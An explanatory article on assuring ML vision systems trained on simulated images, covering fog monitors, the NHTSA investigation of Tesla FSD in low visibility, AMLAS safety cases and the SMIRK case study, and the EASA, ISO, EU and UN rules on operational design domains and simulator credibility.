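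An autoencoder needs no fog images for training, only clear ones, but someone still has to choose the threshold at which it rejects an image. Borg and colleagues set theirs so that it rejected about as many images as there were outliers in their validation data. The only objects in their development data that the system should have rejected were simulated cylinders. They warn that using a simulator particularly limits the validity of such negative examples. The same warning applies to simulated fog, which is also a negative example.

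The sim-to-real gap makes fog harder to detect if the clear training images are also synthetic. Say the average error is 0.002 on simulated clear images, 0.005 on real clear images and 0.006 in real fog. At a threshold of 0.004, the alarm sounds on real images whether or not there is fog. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.007 to stop the false alarms, the alarm no longer sounds in fog either.

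Fog can lower the reconstruction error because it removes fine detail, the hardest part of an image to reconstruct. If most of the error comes from detail and fog halves the contrast, the squared error falls to about a quarter, and the monitor rates the foggy image as more normal than a clear one. An alarm for unusually low errors would help, but setting its threshold requires images of real fog.

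The monitor requires much less from those real images than the pedestrian detector does. A foggy image and a visibility reading are enough, so nobody has to walk in front of the car or draw boxes around pedestrians. By the formula used earlier for miss rates, 59 independent foggy occasions without a missed alarm support the claim that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of such occasions, and 299 support a limit of 1%.

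### Why about half the alarms can be false

A hypothetical monitor catches 95% of foggy hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of clear ones. If 1% of operating hours are foggy and each alarm stops the vehicle once, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 foggy hours in every 10,000. It misses the other 5, so foggy operation falls from 1% of hours to 0.05%. The monitor also raises false alarms in 99 of the 9,900 clear hours, so 99 of the 194 stops, or about 51%, are false.

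The proportion depends heavily on how common fog is, even though the monitor stays the same:

| Share of hours with fog | Undetected foggy operation | Share of stops that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% of hours | 9% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 91% |

A monitor that works well in a foggy port may therefore seem broken in a dry inland city. When most alarms are false, drivers and operators start to ignore them or ask the developer to make the monitor less sensitive. If a new threshold cuts false alarms to 0.1% of clear hours but the monitor then catches only 80% of foggy hours, false stops fall from 99 to about 10, and undetected foggy hours rise from 5 to 20. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the detector performs in fog, and the restriction was imposed because that is unknown.

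Waiting for several alarms in a row filters out brief false ones, such as those caused by a flash of reflected sunlight, but delays the warning. A car at 70 mph travels about 156 metres in five seconds, so with a five-second delay it would be well into the fog before the monitor reported it.

The 5 undetected hours are unlikely to be a random sample of fog, either. If the monitor and the detector use the same camera, and perhaps the same training images, the same kind of fog may well cause both to fail. A rain or visibility sensor that works on a different principle is therefore worth having, even if its error rates are no better.

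### Tesla's warnings of degraded vision

The best-documented case of regulators scrutinizing a monitor is that of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires driver supervision. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and introduced a program to detect degraded camera vision and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility.

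By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first phase, reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its vision, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Comparing camera detections with radar can reveal that kind of failure, but a camera-only system cannot make this comparison.

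A useful test of a monitor scores an alarm as a miss if it leaves too little time to respond. In a table of detection rates, an alarm raised half a second before impact would count as a success, even though the driver could do nothing in that time.

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. That estimate is weak evidence of how often the updated monitor works in general, since the nine crashes are a small group of known failures. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, so nobody outside the company can calculate a miss rate from the published cases.

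On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, with six more incidents to examine. This stage is often the last before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. By early October 2026, there had been no recall and no published reply from Tesla.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla questions that would suit any developer of a monitor. For two versions of Tesla's monitor, it requests the number of images of fog, glare and airborne dust in the training, validation and test data, the alarm thresholds, and the counts of correct, false and missed alarms. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all.

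Other NHTSA questions concern the driver, who is the last monitor if the software fails. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks for the reasons and for any tests of the effect on drivers. Drivers also have little reason to watch for fog if they believe statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and NHTSA asks whether such statements match the system's abilities.

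None of these NHTSA documents links the crashes to simulated training images. In the letter, NHTSA mentions simulation only as a form of testing and a way to recreate what the car's screen displayed. It does not ask whether the images of fog, glare and dust came from cameras or a simulator.

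## Writing the safety argument

Before the first car with a new monitor reaches a customer, a developer could answer most of the questions NHTSA sent to Tesla. These answers usually go in the safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The same detector can therefore have a sound safety case for daylight but none for night.

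### Claims, context, assumptions and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim, for example that a runway detector misses fewer than 1% of runways in permitted conditions. The context specifies the detector version and the permitted conditions. Assumptions are statements that the safety case relies on without supporting them in the same document, for example that the airport's visibility instrument is accurate. If a claim is too broad for a single test, the writer splits it into narrower claims and explains why together they are enough to support it. Each of the narrowest claims needs evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record.

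Safety engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses a different shape for each type of element. The diagram makes it easy to find a claim with no evidence under it. It helps less when the evidence is weak, because a test in simulated fog looks the same in the diagram as a test in real fog.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is a procedure for writing the part of a safety case that deals with a machine-learning component. Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of York, divided it into six stages and supplied a template argument for each:

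| Stage | What the developer does | What happens if foggy images are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | describes the operating environment and the safety requirements that fall to the component | the description has to exclude fog |
| 2. Requirements | turns these into measurable limits on performance and robustness | the limits apply only in clear air |
| 3. Data | specifies, generates and checks the images | the check finds no fog |
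| 4. Learning | trains several models, tests them and selects one | no internal test can expose failures in fog |
| 5. Verification | has independent staff test the model on images hidden from its developers | the results do not cover fog |
| 6. Deployment | installs the model and tests the complete system | something has to keep the system out of fog |

Developers usually repeat the stages. If a model fails in bright sunlight, for instance, they may go back to the data stage and collect more sunny images.

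AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. Its first template contains an explicit assumption that the safety requirements passed down from the vehicle are correct, and the vehicle's own safety case has to support that assumption. Keeping the car out of fog is often handled at the vehicle level too, so the two safety cases have to agree on which system enforces that restriction.

### Where a missing condition belongs in the argument

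Suppose a developer has no usable images of fog. Excluding fog from the context makes the main claim narrower and easier to support, but on its own it also hides the omission, because a reader sees only the conditions that remain. The author should cite the description of the intended operation beside the ODD so that the reader can see what the developer removed.

The gap also affects the data requirements. For a vehicle that drives at all hours, Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring images from all times of day, including images taken in sunlight, under cloud, by headlights on rural roads and under urban street lamps. A developer with only daytime images fails this requirement and must collect more or narrow the ODD. Hawkins and colleagues accept that few datasets cover every combination of conditions, but ask the developer to identify the missing combinations and explain why the system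 is safe despite these gaps.

For simulated images, the developer must also identify how the simulation differs from the real world and show that these differences do not matter for safety. This is probably the hardest requirement for anyone who relies on simulated weather, and Hawkins and colleagues do not prescribe a method or a threshold for meeting it.

Once fog is outside the ODD, the safety case needs a claim that the system will not operate in fog. The evidence could be the share of real foggy occasions on which the monitor raised an alarm in time. This claim is easy to forget because the argument about the detector looks complete without it.

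The author should also record reasons why a claim might be false, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, if the team tuned its fog monitor on simulated fog, the author should note this next to the claim that the car stays out of fog. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) mentions attempts to generate defeaters with large language models. A language model may well suggest doubts that the author overlooked, but someone still has to check whether those doubts are justified.

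### SMIRK from hazard to test

Borg and colleagues published the complete safety case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake described in the previous section. Its 34 items range from the safety requirements to the training images and test results. The team believes it was the first outside the York group to apply all of AMLAS. The task was manageable because the ODD is tiny and limited to clear daytime conditions. The ODD also requires the pedestrian to move in a straight line at less than 15 km/h and the sensors to be clean.

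One requirement runs through the safety case as follows:

1. A hazard workshop finds that SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, with a high risk of death.
2. SMIRK must therefore brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. The pedestrian detector must recognise pedestrians in all valid scenarios in which the radar predicts a collision within four seconds.
4. The miss rate within 50 metres must not exceed 7%.
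5. The images must include every type of pedestrian that belongs to the ODD.
6. Independent testers count the misses on images that the developers have not used.

The safety case needs a risk-based justification for moving from "all valid scenarios" to a 7% miss rate, but it gives none. Borg and colleagues took a related requirement, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance, where examples are only illustrative. The 7% limit is 100% minus that figure. They checked that SMIRK could achieve 93%, but this does not show that the limit is safe.

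The requirement to include every type of pedestrian is weaker than it sounds. Borg and colleagues defined the pedestrians in the ODD from the human figures in the catalogue of their simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, rather than by observing who walks along country roads. All the children are therefore boys, all the road workers are men, and nobody uses a wheelchair. A dataset with all the chosen figures meets the requirement by definition. This is a small example of the problem described earlier, in which a developer writes the ODD to match the simulator.

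The dataset shows each of eight figures in 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928 scenarios. In 560 of the 616, the figure crosses the road from either side, at one of four speeds and one of seven angles, starting from one of ten distances. In the other 56, it walks along the road. Another 100 scenarios show simple shapes that SMIRK should ignore. The car with the camera stands still in every scenario.

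Borg and colleagues divided the figures and shapes among three sets of images:

| Set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, businessman | cylinder |
| Internal test | woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | sphere, cone |
| Verification | businesswoman, boy, construction worker | cube, pyramid |

The detector learned from images of three people, and the final test used images of three others. Engineers from Infotiv, a company that had no part in training the model, led the verification.

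### What the tests found

Borg and colleagues tested the detector alone and then together with the autoencoder, which rejects detections that look unlike the training images. The verification results were:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
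| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, so SMIRK needed the autoencoder to meet it. The autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid, but it also rejected so many real pedestrians that the miss rate rose about eighteenfold.

The last limit in the table differs from the written requirement, under which 99% of the sequences must have no more than one miss, so at most 1% may have two or more. The detector alone meets this stricter limit, but the complete system, at 2.3%, does not. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but it meets this one only under the 3% limit in their results table.

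All the single-image rates are calculated over the total number of images, including those without a pedestrian. About 5,900 of the 158,066 images within 80 metres show nobody, so a perfect detector would score only 96.3% in the first row, and would fail if the testers added enough pictures of an empty road. Counting only images with pedestrians changes the miss rates little, to 0.19% and 3.4% within 50 metres. The false positive rate changes much more when only images without pedestrians are counted. Roughly half of the detector's 330 false positives were pyramids, or about 165 in 5,900 images, which is a rate of 2.8%. Most of the others were boxes around a child that overlapped the true box too little to count as correct, and braking would have been right in those cases.

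The miss rate for one figure is also much worse than the average. Borg and colleagues examined children as the most difficult group and found a miss rate of only 0.81% within 50 metres. But their results for separate groups show that the autoencoder added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these involved the construction worker. The three figures walked through the same scenarios, so each should appear in about 29,000 of the 87,012 pedestrian images at that range. The worker's miss rate is then about 9%, above the 7% limit.

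The construction worker's clothes may have looked unusual to an autoencoder trained on people in casual and office wear. The full dataset included him, to meet the data requirement, but the development set did not. Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the people in the development set out of the verification set, so that verification would involve unfamiliar people. The test exposed a weakness that is not visible in the overall figure of 3.2%. SMIRK braked in all four driving tests with the worker.

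The detector also missed pedestrians who were partly out of view in 165 of 1,031 images (16%), and in 22% with the autoencoder. Borg and colleagues call these pedestrians occluded, but the term covers only people at the edge of the picture, since the ODD has no parked cars that could hide them. The detector's misses within 50 metres also total 165, so probably all its close-range misses were of pedestrians partly out of view.

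For the driving tests, Borg and colleagues selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of parameter values occurred. SMIRK braked in all 25, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 23. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit the pedestrian at almost full speed. In the other, the pedestrian was 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s. Both count as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake.

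That criterion is reasonable for a pedestrian detector, which can't shorten a stopping distance. It is too weak for the whole brake system, whose safety case would have to justify these two collisions. SMIRK also did not brake for the simple shapes in any of the 13 scenarios that tested for false braking. Even if the 25 pedestrian scenarios were independent, they would support only a claim that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 11% of such cases.

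### The shared simulator

The strong results all depend on one simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, which supplied the list of pedestrians, the training images, the verification images and the driving tests. None of the tests would therefore reveal an error in how the simulator renders clothing or sunlight.

AMLAS includes a claim that addresses this problem, that the test environment represents the one in which the system will operate, but Hawkins and colleagues do not develop it further. The claim is true for SMIRK because the system operates only in the simulator, so its safety case is internally coherent. However, the safety case provides no evidence about SMIRK's safety on real roads, and Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK must never be used in a real vehicle.

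The check of the images shows how easily a developer could overlook this limit. It involved reviewing the scripts that generated the images and inspecting a sample by hand. Such a check can confirm that the scripts produce the scenes in the operational design domain (ODD), but finding out whether those scenes look like real roads would require comparing them with photographs.

Other simulator errors could matter too. Borg and colleagues gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape a simplistic spherical one, and they acknowledge that better signatures might have changed the results of the driving tests. They also found the negative examples too uniform. Apart from moving clouds, nothing appears in a scene unless a script puts it there, whereas a real roadside has bushes, signs and animals that a detector could mistake for a person. They consider it still an open question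 how to specify negative examples for synthetic data.

They reply that they wanted to give researchers a complete and open safety case to study and reuse. They expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to real vehicles, and the data and deployment stages to need the most change. This is a fair defence, because companies rarely publish such material and the industrial partners were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply liability. Outsiders can calculate the miss rate for the construction worker only because the results for each group were published.

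Borg and colleagues also recommend moving SMIRK to other simulators, because they earlier found that very similar tests could give considerably different results in two simulators. Testing in a second simulator would expose errors that the two do not share, but not a fault common to both, such as a lens that stays dry in the rain.

The safety argument would have another gap even if the simulator were perfect. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) planned for SMIRK to signal to the car whether it was within its ODD. As the previous section explained, nothing in the finished version checks the clear-weather limit, so the safety case cannot show that SMIRK stays within its ODD. The autoencoder had given promising results for nightfall and heavy fog when it used whole images, but Borg and colleagues switched to cropped images so that it could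 reject simple shapes. The 2021 plan also included a later version that would handle weather, curves and several pedestrians, trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images.

### Making the simulator an explicit concern

Readers of the SMIRK safety case have to work out for themselves that the shared simulator is a problem. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method in which the developer considers such problems from the start. The method uses a list of known weaknesses of machine learning, such as inaccurate labels, lack of robustness and problems with synthetic data. For each weakness that applies, the developer sets goals and then writes requirements that are either met or not met. Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate the method on a driverless regional train, whose track detector marks the pixels that belong to the rails.

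For synthetic data, they set two goals. The first is that the model performs about equally well on real and synthetic images:

$$|P(D_{\text{real}}) - P(D_{\text{synth}})| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $P$ is the model's score, $D_{\text{real}}$ and $D_{\text{synth}}$ are the two sets of images, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable difference. The second goal is for the model to process both kinds of image similarly. To test this, the developer records how strongly the units in chosen layers of the network respond to each set, and measures the distance between the two distributions of responses. Schnitzer and colleagues add this test because they consider the score comparison too dependent on the choice of images.

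This method would have stopped the SMIRK argument at an obvious point. The dataset contains no real photographs, so nobody could have calculated $P(D_{\text{real}})$, and the requirement would have stayed open even after a review of the scripts.

An average can still hide the difference in a rare condition. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on synthetic images of both clear weather and fog, 0.78 on real clear images and 0.40 on real fog. If 5% of the images in each set show fog, the average on real images is

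$$0.95 \times 0.78 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.761$$

The overall difference of 0.039 is within a limit of 0.05, but the difference in fog is 0.40. Each condition should therefore have its own comparison.

Schnitzer and colleagues require a minimum score in every condition of the ODD. A minimum of 0.60 would exclude this model from operating in fog if it were tested on real foggy images. But real images of every condition are scarce, so they propose creating the missing ones by altering real pictures. The model might score near 0.80 on artificial fog and pass. They acknowledge that the developer has to justify such images, which again requires a comparison with real fog.

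The second goal is also limited, because similar responses inside the network do not guarantee correct results. A developer can use domain adaptation to make the responses more alike without improving detection in fog. Schnitzer and colleagues set no thresholds, report no test results, and do not claim that their measures are sufficient. For a missing condition, their method is useful mainly because it requires the developer to write down a comparison with real images and leave it visibly unfinished if there are none.

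More recent work builds on AMLAS and similar methods. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* turns the safety argument for an object detector into a form that software can process and calculates confidence values from evidence about the model and its operation. This could help keep the argument up to date as conditions change. But if the developer enters a result from simulated fog as though it came from real fog, the calculated confidence will be too high.

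### A sample argument for a daylight-only detector

Consider an invented delivery cart that drives at up to 15 km/h on a fenced site at 52° north. Its pedestrian detector learned entirely from synthetic images, and the simulator's night scenes are merely darkened day scenes. A short safety argument might look like this:

| Part | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | in service, the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians within 20 m | the claims about limits, performance and enforcement |
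| Context | dry weather, visibility of at least 1 km, sun at least 10° above the horizon, no covered areas | the ODD, with night, rain and fog listed as removed from the intended operation |
| Assumption | a miss rate of 1% is acceptable at this speed | hazard analysis for the whole cart |
| Limits | the ODD excludes every condition that the training images lack or render badly | inventory of conditions |
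| Performance (weakest step) | within the ODD, the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians | 299 independent encounters staged on the site, with the real camera and no misses |
| Enforcement | the cart does not run outside the ODD | tests of the clock, the rain and visibility sensors, and the map that bars covered areas |
| Recorded doubt | all 299 encounters took place in June, with the sun above 30° | none yet |

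The evidence for performance comes from real images, so the argument does not depend on the simulator being realistic in daylight. If the simulator had rendered sunlight badly enough to impair detection, the detector would probably have missed people during the staged encounters.

The performance claim is the weakest step because it covers more conditions than the tests did. At 52° north, the December sun never rises above about 15°, so every permitted hour that month has low light, long shadows and possibly glare, none of which occurred in the test encounters. The developer could raise the minimum sun elevation to 30°, but the cart would be idle from about mid-October to the end of February. It could instead stage another 299 encounters with the sun between 10° and 30°, and keep the 30° minimum only until the results are in.

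## What regulators and standards ask for

An assessor must approve the safety case. In Europe, the assessor usually works for EASA if the case is for an aircraft, and for or on behalf of a national type-approval authority if it is for a car. The assessor can ask for better evidence on any point but can insist only where a binding rule supports the request. For a vision system trained on simulated images, the assessor will want to know whether the data cover the ODD, whether the simulator is credible, and what prevents use outside the ODD. EU law already has binding rules on these points for driverless vehicles, though they apply more to the tests than to the training images. For aircraft, the texts on machine learning are still guidance, proposals and drafts.

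### Guidance and drafts for aircraft

The most detailed European text is the concept paper mentioned earlier, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. It covers systems that assist a person or work with one. The applicant defines the parameters of the ODD, sets requirements for the completeness and representativeness of the data, and collects images that meet them. The system must also be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the limits where the applicant has established the system's performance. The paper sets no minimum number of images and no maximum difference between simulated and real results.

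Issue 2 of the concept paper is guidance, so an applicant who misses one of its objectives breaks no law. However, EASA can impose special conditions on an unusual design under its ordinary certification rules, and the concept paper is an obvious source for them. EASA also recognised that applicants needed methods for meeting the objectives, and from May 2022 to May 2024 it managed a €1.475 million research project to find them. According to EASA, the project's first task concerned the completeness and representativeness of data.

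EASA is now turning the concept paper into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways to meet them. It is a consultation document and is not binding. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gives a consultation period of three months and mentions a second proposal, planned for 2026. The second proposal matters for a runway detector because it is meant to carry the general specifications into the rules for each area of aviation, including its products and services.

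The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, are writing it as ED-324/ARP6983. When EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026. Developers who claim compliance with ED-324 today can only be referring to a draft.

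*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes an approach that it calls a cornerstone of the future standard. The developer sorts the data that describe the ODD into categories, assesses how each could affect the system around the model, and chooses assurance activities and a system architecture to limit the effect. For a runway detector, the developer would probably need more images and tests if the ODD includes low sun, and a monitor or a second source of guidance if it excludes fog.

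### Two voluntary standards for cars

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A camera and its software may work exactly as built and still miss a pedestrian in glare. ISO calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. The developer looks for triggering conditions, evaluates the risk, and then improves the function or restricts its use. The developer also runs tests to find triggering conditions that nobody has thought of. For a detector that has learned nothing about fog, fog is the triggering condition and a narrower ODD is one of the remedies.

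ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of analysis to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for datasets, the search for gaps in them, and the argument that the finished system is safe enough. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full international standard.

Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a general limit on missed pedestrians or a minimum number of foggy images. EU law requires anyone who assesses the safety concept of a driverless vehicle to be competent in ISO/PAS 21448, the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448, but this provision does not oblige the manufacturer to use it.

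### What EU law requires of driverless vehicles

The binding text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It governs type approval, in which an authority certifies a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. It covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and automated valet parking. A system that needs a supervising driver, such as Tesla's FSD, is outside its scope. These are the main provisions:

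| Subject | Provision | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the ODD | Annex III, Part 3, points 1, 3 and 7 | pass tests in different environmental conditions, and show that the vehicle is also safe in untested conditions within the ODD |
| Credibility of the simulator | Annex III, Part 2, point 4.2, and Part 4 | state the simulator's scope, compare its results with physical tests, and estimate the uncertainty |
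| Use outside the ODD | Annex II, point 3 | build a system that recognises and anticipates the limits of its ODD and stops the vehicle safely when it reaches them |

The coverage provisions apply to tests of the vehicle, not to its training images, so a manufacturer may train a detector entirely on simulated images if the vehicle then passes. But if the ODD includes fog and nobody has tested the vehicle in fog, the manufacturer must show "to the satisfaction of the type-approval authority" that the vehicle is safe in fog. Removing fog from the ODD is usually easier, and point 3.1.4 of Annex II lets the manufacturer set the limits of the ODD.

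Annex II requires the system to recognise fog and mist, along with rain, snow, time of day and light intensity. The operating manual must state environmental limits such as "no snow", and the manufacturer must report cases in which the system operated outside its ODD. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake described earlier, would not meet the recognition requirement because it does not check the weather.

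Part 4 of Annex III explains how a manufacturer shows that a simulator is credible. The manufacturer writes a simulation handbook that covers these steps:

1. State what the simulator is for, what it assumes and what it cannot do.
2. Check the code and estimate the numerical errors.
3. Find the settings that most affect the results.
4. Compare simulated and real results, using a measure such as the detection rate.
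5. Estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary.

The manufacturer may validate the weather model and the camera model separately or together. It also chooses and must justify the largest acceptable difference between simulated and real results. The authority assesses the handbook and may run its own physical tests.

In a hypothetical test, a detector finds 92% of pedestrians in simulated rain and 44 of 50, or 88%, in real rain. The 4-point difference is within the manufacturer's 5-point limit. But with only 50 independent pedestrians, the true detection rate in real rain could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%, so the simulation might overstate the detection rate by as much as 16 points. The assessor should ask for more real encounters or a much larger margin.

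Under point 1.5, Part 4 applies to simulators that the manufacturer uses to validate the driving system, so it does not cover one that only produces training images. This exclusion seems reasonable if the system is validated some other way, since poor training images should then lead to poor test results. If the manufacturer also validates with the same simulator, as SMIRK's developers did, the tests can share the training images' errors and fail to reveal them, unless the comparisons with reality do.

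Simulation also cannot replace the physical tests required for approval. These include tests with a pedestrian standing in the lane and with one crossing it at 5 km/h. But the list gives no visibility distance or rainfall rate, so the authority has to choose conditions that are difficult enough.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules, effective 24 March 2026. It left the requirements for simulators unchanged and added an annex on automated valet parking, to prepare for approvals without the previous limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

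The tests in the new annex use a "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies as the smallest vulnerable road user its parking system can detect. Read literally, this definition would allow a manufacturer whose system misses toddlers to specify a larger child and pass the tests that use this object. The annex separately requires the vehicle to avoid all collisions with road users who cross its path, and the authority can ask for additional scenarios. It should do so if the specified object is larger than the smallest child likely to enter the car park.

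### The UN rules approved in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving, but this approval did not put them into force. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

The first text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft. It will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months. That period ends in late January 2027, so an assessor cannot yet grant or refuse an approval under the regulation. The other text is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement, and countries apply it through national law.

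A Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted both texts explained that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. His remarks appear in session reports collected in *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. This approach gives the assessor's judgement even more weight than it has under the EU rules.

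GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) summarises a late change to the global technical regulation. A new paragraph, 5.2.1.8.1, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. A manufacturer whose test simulator cannot render fog would have to record that. Draft guidance on both texts also explains how to assess a simulator's credibility, but according to GlobalAutoRegs it adds no obligations. The responsible UN working party was still discussing a revised version in September 2026.

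### How far Article 10 of the AI Act reaches

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets data requirements for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Paragraph 3 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. Under paragraph 4, the data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to be used. Paragraph 2 also requires the provider to identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them. A provider that trained a pedestrian detector only on summer images but intended it for Norwegian winters would have trouble meeting any of these requirements.

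But Article 10 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems from most of the Act if they are in products covered by certain older laws, including those on vehicle approval and civil aviation. Articles 102 to 109 amend the older laws so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 109 amends the law on which the EU bases its rules for driverless vehicles, and Article 108 amends the one on aviation. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An assessor therefore cannot reject a runway detector for breaching Article 10, although later aviation rules may contain similar requirements.

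An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates on which the high-risk requirements start to apply, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Makers of cars and aircraft will have no direct duty under Article 10 from either date.

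### An invented file for a runway detector

Suppose a company asks EASA to approve a runway detector for daylight landings in a small aeroplane, with a pilot supervising. All its training images are simulated. The company claims that the detector misses fewer than 1% of runways within its ODD, which requires a visibility of at least 31 km and the sun at least 10° above the horizon. An assessor who used the concept paper as a yardstick might respond as follows:

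| Item in the file | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the intended operation, with night, rain and fog marked as removed | accept | the omissions are visible |
| 60,000 simulated images, counted by distance, angle and airport after cleaning | accept for geometry | runway corners match surveyed positions |
| 600 of these images with the sun between 10° and 20° | query | nobody has compared them with photographs |
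| Detection rate of 99.6% on simulated test images | refuse as proof of real performance | training and test images come from the same simulator |
| 60 independent real approaches without a miss | refuse as proof of the 1% claim | they support a limit of about 5%, and 1% needs 299 |
| Sun limit checked by clock and position | accept | the calculation is reliable |
| Visibility limit checked by routine airport reports | refuse | the reports do not distinguish 10 km from 31 km |
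| Haze alarm tuned on simulated haze | query | its miss rate in real haze is unknown |
| Manual that permits use "in good weather" | refuse | pilots cannot check such a limit |

Refusing an item here means rejecting it as evidence for a particular claim. The simulated test score can still stay in the file as a development record, for example to show that a software update did not make the detector worse.

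The company could weaken its claim to a 5% miss rate, which the 60 approaches would support if they covered the whole ODD, including low sun. The assessor would then have to decide whether missing one runway in 20 is acceptable. That rate may be reasonable if the pilot can see the runway and the system clearly reports that it has found nothing, but it would be much harder to defend if the pilot relied on the detector. The concept paper does not give a figure for either case.

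For a driverless shuttle in the EU, binding law would require some of these responses. The authority could not approve the shuttle on simulated tests alone, or if the shuttle had no way to recognise fog.

### Whether the rules should set numbers

The EU rules for driverless vehicles do contain one number. A footnote to point 7.1.1 of Annex II suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but the figure is only indicative and manufacturers may use other measures. It is also hard to turn into a requirement for a detector. Suppose a shuttle meets a pedestrian in its path once every 10 hours, and one in ten pedestrians it fails to detect is killed. For a miss rate $p$, the expected number of deaths per hour is

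$$0.1 \times p \times 0.1 = 0.01\,p$$

To stay within 10⁻⁷, the shuttle may miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000, even if it causes no deaths in any other way. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. In practice, the manufacturer has to combine tests with an argument about speed, other sensors and fallback, and the authority has to judge them together.

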